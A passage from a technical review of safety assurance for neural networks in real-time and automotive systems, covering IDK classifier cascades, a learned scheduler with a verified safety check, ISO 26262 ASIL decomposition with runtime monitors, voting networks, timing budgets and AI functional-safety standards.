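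Baruah and colleagues note that the success rates are not critical to safety here, because an incorrect rate only makes the cascade slower on average. The slowdown can still be large. In *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) note that a cascade's responsiveness depends heavily on the accuracy of the predictions behind it. The durations are critical to safety, because the guarantee that the cascade meets its deadline depends on them.

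### When a confident classifier is wrong

The 2021 method assumes that a classifier is right whenever it is confident enough to return a class. If the fast classifier confidently labels a pedestrian as a road sign, the cascade stops before the slower classifier runs. The cascade can therefore make errors that the slower classifier alone would have avoided.

*Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification* (Baruah, Bate and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tolerates F faulty classifiers by requiring the same answer from F + 1 IDK classifiers that can check each other. Two classifiers that use the same camera may not count as a check, because one bad image could mislead both. If the answers differ, or too few classifiers return one, the system runs the deterministic classifier and uses its answer. The cascade must meet its deadline with or without faults,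 but engineers choose the classifiers to minimise the expected duration without faults, because they assume faults are rare.

Requiring classifiers to agree makes a cascade much harder to justify. Suppose a camera classifier and a radar classifier each take 5 time units and independently succeed on 60% of inputs. A fixed cascade that tolerates one fault always runs both, even if the first returns IDK, and then runs the deterministic classifier unless both have returned a class. Both return a class for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of inputs, so if the deterministic classifier takes d, the expected duration is 10 + 0.64d. This saves time only if d is above about 28. Without fault tolerance, running just one of these classifiers before the deterministic one would save time if d were above about 8.3.

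*Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers* (Baruah and Burns, 2025) reduces the average running time by choosing the next classifier according to the results so far. In its example, two pairs of classifiers can each confirm an answer. One pair takes 1 + 48 time units and the other 25 + 25, and each pair succeeds on about half of the inputs. A fixed order runs the first pair and then, if necessary, the second, for an average of 74 time units. The new method also runs the 1-unit classifier first, but if it returns IDK, its partner would fail too, so the system goes directly to the second pair, which reduces the average to 50.

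Baruah and Burns designed that example to show the method at its best. In a real case study of vehicle detection with microphones, a ground-vibration sensor and a camera, the method saved only about 1.1%. Preparing the decision table for 12 classifiers took up to 75 minutes on a laptop, which is acceptable because engineers do this before deployment.

All of these methods still need a final classifier that either has no faults or can handle its own faults. For many perception tasks no such classifier exists. Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program the function by hand, and requiring a deterministic classifier amounts to requiring that same function. The agreement rule also depends on a correct list of which classifiers can check each other. Two networks with different sensors could still share a weakness if their developers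 left the same rare situation out of both sets of training data.

### Scheduling inference by deadline

When several networks share accelerators, the order in which they run affects which results arrive on time. Some schedulers run the inference with the nearest deadline first. Others schedule the inferences with hard deadlines in advance and run the rest in the gaps. A learned scheduler can adapt to changing loads, but nobody can prove that a trained policy will always make a safe choice.

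The scheduler that Blanco and colleagues published in October 2026 keeps its learned policy separate from the timing guarantee. It handles hard inferences, which repeat at fixed periods and must never be late, and soft requests, which arrive unpredictably from several clients. It assigns each network to accelerators layer by layer.

Before the system starts, engineers draw up a reference timetable that contains only the hard inferences and allows each layer its WCET. While the system runs, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards, proposes every 5 ms what each accelerator should do next. A fixed program then compares the proposal with the reference timetable at a cut-off time, which can differ between accelerators. Neither schedule may have a hard layer in progress on an accelerator at its cut-off. The program checks four conditions:

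1. The proposed schedule is valid. Each hard layer runs on a suitable accelerator and after the layers it depends on, and no accelerator runs two layers at once.
2. Any hard inference whose final layers finish before the cut-off meets its deadline.
3. The proposal completes every hard layer that the reference timetable would have completed by then.
4. If a completed layer has a successor still to run, it finishes before the successor's start time in the reference timetable.

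If the proposal passes, the system carries it out, and the remaining hard layers can still run at their reference times. If it fails, the system discards the proposed soft work and follows the reference timetable up to the cut-off. Blanco and colleagues prove that this protects every hard deadline whatever the policy proposes, as long as the WCETs are correct.

Suppose the reference timetable runs a hard layer on one accelerator from 0 to 2 ms and its successor on another from 6 to 8 ms, and the cut-off is 5 ms. The policy proposes to run a soft request from 0 to 3 ms and the hard layer from 3 to 5 ms. The program accepts the proposal because the hard layer finishes by the cut-off and its successor can still start at 6 ms. If the soft request took 4 ms, the hard layer would still be running at 5 ms, so the program would reject the proposal.

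A simpler check that compares only the total remaining work with the total remaining time can accept an impossible schedule. For example, three 6 ms layers need 18 ms, and two accelerators with 10 ms left on each provide 20 ms, but one accelerator would have to run two layers, which takes 12 ms.

### What the learned scheduler achieved

Blanco and colleagues simulated six accelerators running image-classification and object-detection networks. They put earlier schedulers that lacked a hard guarantee inside the same safety check, so the comparison mainly measures how well each scheduler handles soft requests.

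| Soft deadlines met | One request every 40 ms on average | One request every 10 ms on average |
|---|---|---|
| New scheduler, all clients | 98.29% | 81.41% |
| Best earlier scheduler, all clients | 96.75% | 59.50% |
| New scheduler, worst-served client | 90.32% | 62.05% |
| Best earlier scheduler, worst-served client | 82.93% | 30.19% |

The new scheduler's advantage is small under moderate load and large under heavy load. Each client required 70, 80 or 90% of its deadlines to be met, and under heavy load even the new scheduler missed at least one client's target. A method that fits soft requests into gaps met 50.74% of deadlines overall, but served some clients very well and others not at all.

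With the safety check on, no inference with a hard deadline was late. With it off, the learned policy met 99.8% of hard deadlines. That was far better than most of the other schedulers, but at that rate a function that runs ten times a second would still miss 72 deadlines an hour. The policy takes about 38 microseconds to run, less than 1% of each 5 ms period, because the scheduler passes it at most 64 layers at a time.

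The proof depends on the WCETs being correct. The simulator's layer times came from profiling, and on a real chip, memory traffic from other programs could make a layer run longer than its bound. The accelerators must also be able to cancel a soft layer at the cut-off. The tiles on AMD's Versal chips could not do this because they must finish any job they start.

*Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (July 2026) applies the same pattern to a network that must keep its data fresh. It derives its safety check from equations for how data ages, and guarantees that no item in the model exceeds its age limit. The guarantee holds only while at least one safe choice remains at each step. Blanco and colleagues, who schedule processor time, do not have to assume this because their reference timetable always supplies a safe choice.

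*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of learned schedulers, distinguishes three claims that engineers should support before releasing a schedule: that it satisfies the constraints, that it performs well, and that the learned method suits the situation. It also calls for a means of recovery when a check fails or the normal method takes too long. Blanco and colleagues prove the first claim for hard deadlines and provide the recovery. They support the other two claims only with simulations, which is acceptable because an error in either would delay only soft requests.

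The same safeguard would not work for a perception network. According to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a monitor can constrain only costs it can observe and actions it can reverse, and a fallback needs its own proof. A proposed timetable fits these limits because a program can check every start and finish time before the accelerators begin, but a program that receives a list of obstacles cannot compare it with the actual road.

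## ISO 26262 decomposition with a neural component and a monitor

Engineers can't use isolation or scheduling to show that a braking network's output is right, but they can base most of the safety evidence on a simpler monitor that overrules the network. In cars, Part 9 of ISO 26262 governs how they may divide a safety requirement between the network and the monitor, a method called ASIL decomposition.

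### Splitting a requirement

Every safety requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal behind it. Decomposition replaces one requirement with two redundant ones and assigns them to elements that are sufficiently independent of each other. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of Part 9, allows these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
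| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. This only helps in remembering the table, because the levels describe how rigorously engineers develop something, and adding them does not give a failure rate. Engineers may split a requirement again, for instance by turning C(D) into B(D) and A(D).

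Several conditions apply:

- Each new requirement must satisfy the original one by itself.
- Engineers must consider each original requirement separately.
- If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original ASIL.
- The targets for random hardware failures stay the same.
- A component that switches between the two elements generally keeps the original level.
- If switching an element off cannot prevent the violation, engineers must show that enough of the system stays available.

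Each element in a decomposition must meet the whole safety requirement by itself, so dividing the requirement between elements does not qualify. For example, if one network detects pedestrians by day and another by night, a failure of either one violates the requirement, so both keep the original ASIL.

Running the same network twice doesn't qualify either, because both copies contain the same design errors. ISO 26262 allows it only if an analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that any shared cause of failure leads to a safe state. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a talk for engineers, describes decomposition as a qualitative method aimed more at design errors than at random hardware faults. Cars have little true redundancy, with only one battery and one fuel pump, so the two elements in a decomposition nearly always differ in design.

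The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), keeps the clause on decomposition and adds an annex on identifying dependent failures. ISO marked the edition for revision in July 2024.

### Independence and common causes

Decomposition requires independence as well as freedom from interference, which covers only failures that spread from one element to another. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that independence also rules out common-cause failures, in which a single event makes both elements fail and violates a safety goal. For example, a braking network interferes with its monitor if it overwrites the monitor's memory. A voltage dip that corrupts both programs at once is a common-cause failure, even though neither program has interfered with the other.

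Suppose the network and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If a voltage dip also disables both once in a million hours, the chance rises about a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁶, and improving either program would hardly reduce it.

Engineers look for such causes in a dependent-failure analysis. They list everything the two elements share, work out how each shared item could disable both, and add measures where needed. The table shows this analysis for a network and a monitor on one chip.

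| Shared item | How both could fail | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The clock slows down, the network's results arrive late, and the monitor's timer runs too slowly to notice | An external timer with its own clock |
| Power supply | A voltage dip corrupts both programs | A voltage detector and a separate circuit that brings the car to a safe state |
| Main memory | A burst of accelerator traffic delays both, or a faulty memory controller corrupts both | Separate memory for the monitor |
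| Sensor | Dirt covers the camera, and neither program sees the pedestrian | A second sensor of a different type, or a test for a blocked lens |
| Training data | Both use neural networks, and neither learned to recognise people in wheelchairs | A monitor without a neural network, or data that a separate team collected |

A partition helps with only part of this list. It can stop the network from overwriting the monitor's memory, but it doesn't provide a second clock or power supply. The hypervisor that enforces the partition is also a shared item. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) notes that timing supervision can detect a faulty clock. That works here only if the supervising timer runs on a different clock.

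Moving the monitor to a microcontroller with its own clock, power supply and memory deals with the first three rows. IEC 61508 describes this kind of "diverse monitor", which Esper and colleagues define as an external monitor on independent hardware. The extra chip offsets some of the savings from consolidation, but it is much easier to argue that two chips are independent than that two partitions are.

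Separate hardware does not prevent failures caused by a shared camera or shared training data. A test for a blocked lens can make a shared camera acceptable if the car slows down whenever the test detects a blockage, because the common cause then leads to a safe state. The test would not help when low sun shines into a clean lens, unless it also detected glare.

### An emergency-braking network rated QM(D)

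Suppose a network examines camera images and commands emergency braking. If the carmaker chooses the D(D) + QM(D) split, the monitor gets ASIL D and the network gets QM(D). ISO recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The network still has a safety requirement, but ordinary quality management can be enough for its development.

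This allows developers to use a large network and retrain it every few months, but the network adds almost nothing to the safety case. The monitor must meet the ASIL D requirement even if the network produces random commands or none at all. The network improves the driving, for example by braking earlier and more gently than the monitor would.

The scheduler may stop a network rated QM(D) during an overload, because the monitor can meet the safety requirement without it. If the monitor cannot, the QM(D) rating was already wrong before the scheduler stopped the network.

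Engineers also have to route all of the network's brake commands through the monitor, because it cannot enforce its limits on commands that bypass it. The software that chooses between the network's command and the fallback must also meet ASIL D, because the decomposition rules generally exclude switching.

An emergency braking system has at least two safety requirements. The car must not brake hard without reason, because the car behind might hit it, and it must brake when a pedestrian is in the way. Part 9 requires engineers to consider these requirements one at a time, and a monitor that works for one may be useless for the other.

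### Preventing dangerous commands

Unjustified braking is the easier case. Suppose the hazard analysis shows that following drivers can cope with up to 0.3 seconds of unexpected hard braking. The monitor measures deceleration and how long it lasts, and releases the brakes before the limit unless a radar also detects an object ahead. It doesn't have to interpret the image, so its code can be short enough for static analysis. If the network commands full braking on an empty road, the monitor still meets the requirement.

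A speed limit for a robot arm works the same way. The monitor compares the measured speed with the limit and cuts the power if the arm exceeds it. In both cases the monitor can measure the dangerous condition directly, and a safe action is available.

Researchers call the general design Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, a simple verified controller stands by, and a decision program switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not keep it safe. For example, a cart moving at 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes that decelerate it at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres to stop. A monitor that reacts when the cart is 1 metre from a wall detects the danger too late to prevent a collision.

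ASTM F3269 standardises this design for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why neural networks need it. DO-178C requires evidence that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each part of the code to a requirement and check that their tests exercise all of it. They cannot trace a network's code this way because the network's behaviour comes from its weights. The monitors and the fallback therefore have to prevent any unintended behaviour from affecting safety.

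Cofer, of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes a demonstration with an aircraft taxiing on a runway. A network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images and guided the steering. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line in three other ways:

- The preferred monitor added up velocity measurements from GPS.
- A conventional vision program looked for the painted line. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS estimate.
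- An inertial monitor calculated position from measured acceleration when both of the others were unavailable.

Another monitor checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data. The system could let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the programs that selected a monitor and chose an action, along with proofs that the programs were correct.

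To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration is good evidence that the design can keep an aircraft safe despite a bad network, but it does not show how often the monitors would fail.

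Its monitors also had independent information about what the network was estimating, because GPS and inertial sensors can measure an aircraft's position without a view of the runway. Emergency braking lacks this advantage, since a car has no such measurement of where an unknown pedestrian is standing.

### Detecting a missed pedestrian

For the requirement to brake for pedestrians, the monitor has to find obstacles itself. The simplest rule is to stop for anything within the car's stopping distance. Whether this works depends on speed. The table assumes a total reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

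| Speed | Distance during the reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.1 m | 2.6 m | 3.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 16.1 m | 18.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 5.6 m | 64.3 m | 69.9 m |

On a shuttle that travels at 20 km/h on a closed site, the monitor could use short-range distance sensors to stop the vehicle for every object less than 4 metres ahead. The shuttle would sometimes stop for a cardboard box, which is inconvenient but safe. The monitor can meet the requirement alone, so the decomposition is justified if the sensors reliably detect people.

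At 100 km/h, the monitor would have to detect obstacles 70 metres ahead, where a bend in the road can put signs, parked cars and crash barriers directly in front of the sensor. Stopping for all of them would make the car brake constantly and endanger the traffic behind it, but the monitor couldn't ignore stationary objects because a pedestrian might be standing still. It would therefore have to tell pedestrians from signs, which is the task the carmaker chose a neural network to do.

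ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes a related problem. If the limits on a network's output are too simple, they restrict it so much that the system behaves like the limiter and the network adds nothing.

Cofer lists four things a monitor can check for problems: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the whole machine. Each has a weakness when the network misses a pedestrian.

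Input monitors check for images unlike the training data, such as scenes in dense fog. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in that data. A network can also miss a pedestrian in an ordinary image. Monitors of internal activity often rely on the network's confidence, but a classifier can be confident and wrong.

Output monitors can compare one result with the next. ZVEI recommends such plausibility checks for data that passes through QM software, using earlier values or other sources to catch a single sporadic fault. If a pedestrian appears in one obstacle list and is missing from the next, a tracking program can keep the pedestrian on the list for a moment. If the network never detected the pedestrian, there is no earlier value to compare. A monitor of the car's own state will detect hard braking or a collision, but an undetected pedestrian does not change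 the car's speed or position before then.

Cofer questions whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They often can for speed, force and position. But nobody has shown a monitor for recognising pedestrians at motorway speed that is both much simpler than the network and good enough to meet the requirement alone.

Carmakers without such a monitor can lower the speed, restrict where the car drives, or keep a driver responsible for braking. A supervising driver can brake when the network misses a pedestrian, which makes the hazard more controllable and can reduce the ASIL of the requirement. This argument does not apply to a car without a driver. Stopping may also be unsafe for such a car, for example in a motorway tunnel, so the fallback might have to steer to a safe place. The fallback would then need its own perception, and engineers would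 have to show that it stays available when the main network fails.

### Two networks and a vote

Another option is the voting arrangement in TR 5469, in which networks check each other.

Suppose each of two networks misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. If the second network misses 5% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, both miss one in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Shared errors therefore matter much more than a small improvement in either network.

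The voting rule also matters. If the car brakes only when both networks detect a pedestrian, it misses about two pedestrians in 1,000, which is worse than with one network. If it brakes when either network detects someone, it misses fewer people but reacts to the false alarms of both. With three networks, a majority vote and independent errors, the car would miss about three pedestrians in a million and would brake unnecessarily only if two networks raised false alarms at the same time.

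Experiments give little support for assuming independent failures. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 programs that students had independently written to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers also tend to misclassify the same images more often than they would if their errors were independent.

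TR 5469 suggests that engineers try to reduce the overlap by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and types of AI, but it gives no measurements of how much each kind of diversity helps. It also suggests using tests and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Such evidence is hard to collect because shared errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that two networks miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million encounters, engineers would need about three million representative encounters without a joint miss.

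Networks can also agree on an answer that is accurate but dangerous. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) give the example of a lane-keeping network whose training data contained no roadworks. It correctly locates the old lane markings, although road workers have removed or replaced them, and the car drifts into the next lane. A second network with the same gap in its data would probably choose the same markings, and the vote would be unanimous. Smith and colleagues expect developers to prevent many anticipated hazards during development, and to rely more on runtime detection and system architecture for unexpected ones.

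Voting also fits badly with decomposition. A B(D) + B(D) split requires ASIL B evidence for each network, sufficient independence between them, and a voting program developed to ASIL D. Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers can argue a conventional program may be free of faults because they can check it against a specification. The same argument is unlikely to work for a network, in their view, because its failures are too easy to find. Two networks without ASIL B evidence therefore cannot meet an ASIL D requirement through decomposition, even if voting measurably improves pedestrian detection.

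Sharing hardware to cut costs creates another dependency. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* notes that voting designs often duplicate or triple the hardware, and examines running the networks side by side on one GPU instead. This uses spare capacity, but makes the GPU, its driver, its memory and its power limit common causes of failure. For example, a crash that spreads through Multi-Process Service would leave the voter with no outputs to compare.

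### Whether the fallback acts in time

A monitor that detects every dangerous command still fails if the fallback acts too late. Engineers calculate how long the car can tolerate a fault before the situation becomes dangerous, then compare that limit with the sum of the longest delays at each step. The illustrative figures below assume a limit of 200 ms.

| Step | Monitor undisturbed | Monitor's response time doubled |
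|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monitor's next run | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Monitor's response time | 16 ms | 32 ms |
| Fallback calculates and sends its command | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Actuator takes effect | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Total | 196 ms | 212 ms |

The monitor runs every 40 ms. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after the monitor has read the network's output, so nearly 40 ms pass before the next run. The total of 196 ms leaves 4 ms to spare, so the monitor's response time can grow from 16 ms to at most 20 ms.

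Interference could easily use up that margin. In Zhang and Ma's tests, GPU inference roughly doubled the run times of robot tasks on the same chip. If the braking network or a cabin assistant slowed the monitor as much, its response time would roughly double and the total would exceed the limit. A test of the monitor's logic would miss this problem, because no data has changed and the monitor still gives the right answer.

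At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 17 centimetres in the extra 12 ms, which may make little difference to an actual accident. The more serious problem is that the calculation no longer proves that the limit holds. If the engineers have not bounded the interference, they cannot assume that it will not exceed a factor of two.

Running the monitor more often doesn't solve the problem. If each run must finish before the next begins, a monitor with a 32 ms response time needs a period of at least 32 ms. The total is then at least 32 + 32 + 60 + 80 = 204 ms, which is still too long. No period works unless the response time is at most 30 ms.

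A better remedy is to keep the fallback running continuously so that a command is always ready. If switching to that command takes 20 ms instead of 60 ms, the total is 172 ms even with the slower monitor. Running the fallback continuously uses processor time in every period, even when nothing goes wrong, and the scheduler must not reassign that time to other tasks. Moving the monitor to its own microcontroller would remove most of the interference.

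The fallback's 60 ms can grow too. If 20 ms of it is computation on the same chip and also doubles, the total in the right-hand column becomes 232 ms. Detection takes longer when the network stops sending messages, because the monitor has to wait until the last message exceeds its maximum age. A maximum age of 50 ms would raise the undisturbed total from 196 to 246 ms, so the designer would need a shorter limit or a faster fallback.

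### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, so a carmaker could complete a correct decomposition and still leave out the most likely cause of an accident, which is a network that runs as designed but fails to detect a person.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that cause. Bensalem and colleagues say it deals with hazards that come from performance limits and from incomplete or unsuitable specifications, even when nothing is broken. They regard this as the crucial gap for learned components, and they criticise existing standards and guidelines for offering general principles but few concrete methods. For the braking network, a carmaker needs ISO 26262 to cover faults such as a corrupted obstacle list, and ISO 21448 to cover lists that are intact but wrong.

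ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published two years later, covers how to apply the ISO 26262 series to AI systems and how AI development interacts with safety work on the whole vehicle. It does not replace Part 9, so a network in a decomposed system still needs to be paired with a sufficiently independent element.

TR 5469 applies to industry in general. It sorts AI by its role in the system and by how well engineers can assure it. The roles are:

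- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. A1 means that it can make decisions automatically, and A2 that it cannot, for example because it only provides diagnostics.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. This includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical.
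- Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is sufficiently separated, for instance by a hypervisor.

The report then defines three classes of technology. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods, but no known methods can sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III. A single product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a deep network may belong to Class I, while the network itself is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

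Under the scheme in TR 5469, a cabin assistant in an effective partition is at level D, where existing safety principles are enough whatever its class. A braking network that decides alone whether to stop the car is at level A1. If a separate monitor can meet the requirement by itself, engineers could argue that the network is at level C, but even there TR 5469 has no suitable set of requirements for Class III technology. This is more cautious than ISO 26262, which accepts quality management for a QM(D) element. The two are hard to compare, though, because the TR 5469 scheme is an example and imposes no requirements.

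ISO and IEC are preparing its successor, TS 22440, in three parts. They plan to put requirements in Part 1, including requirements for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, which ISO/IEC lists under *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

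In aviation, EASA published a concept paper in 2024 with objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning in aircraft. ASTM's 2021 revision of F3269 extended it beyond unmanned aircraft. Cofer described a goal for that practice in which the FAA would accept the monitors and the architecture as sufficient. Developers, including those who retrain their networks, could then change the complex function without certifying the aircraft again.
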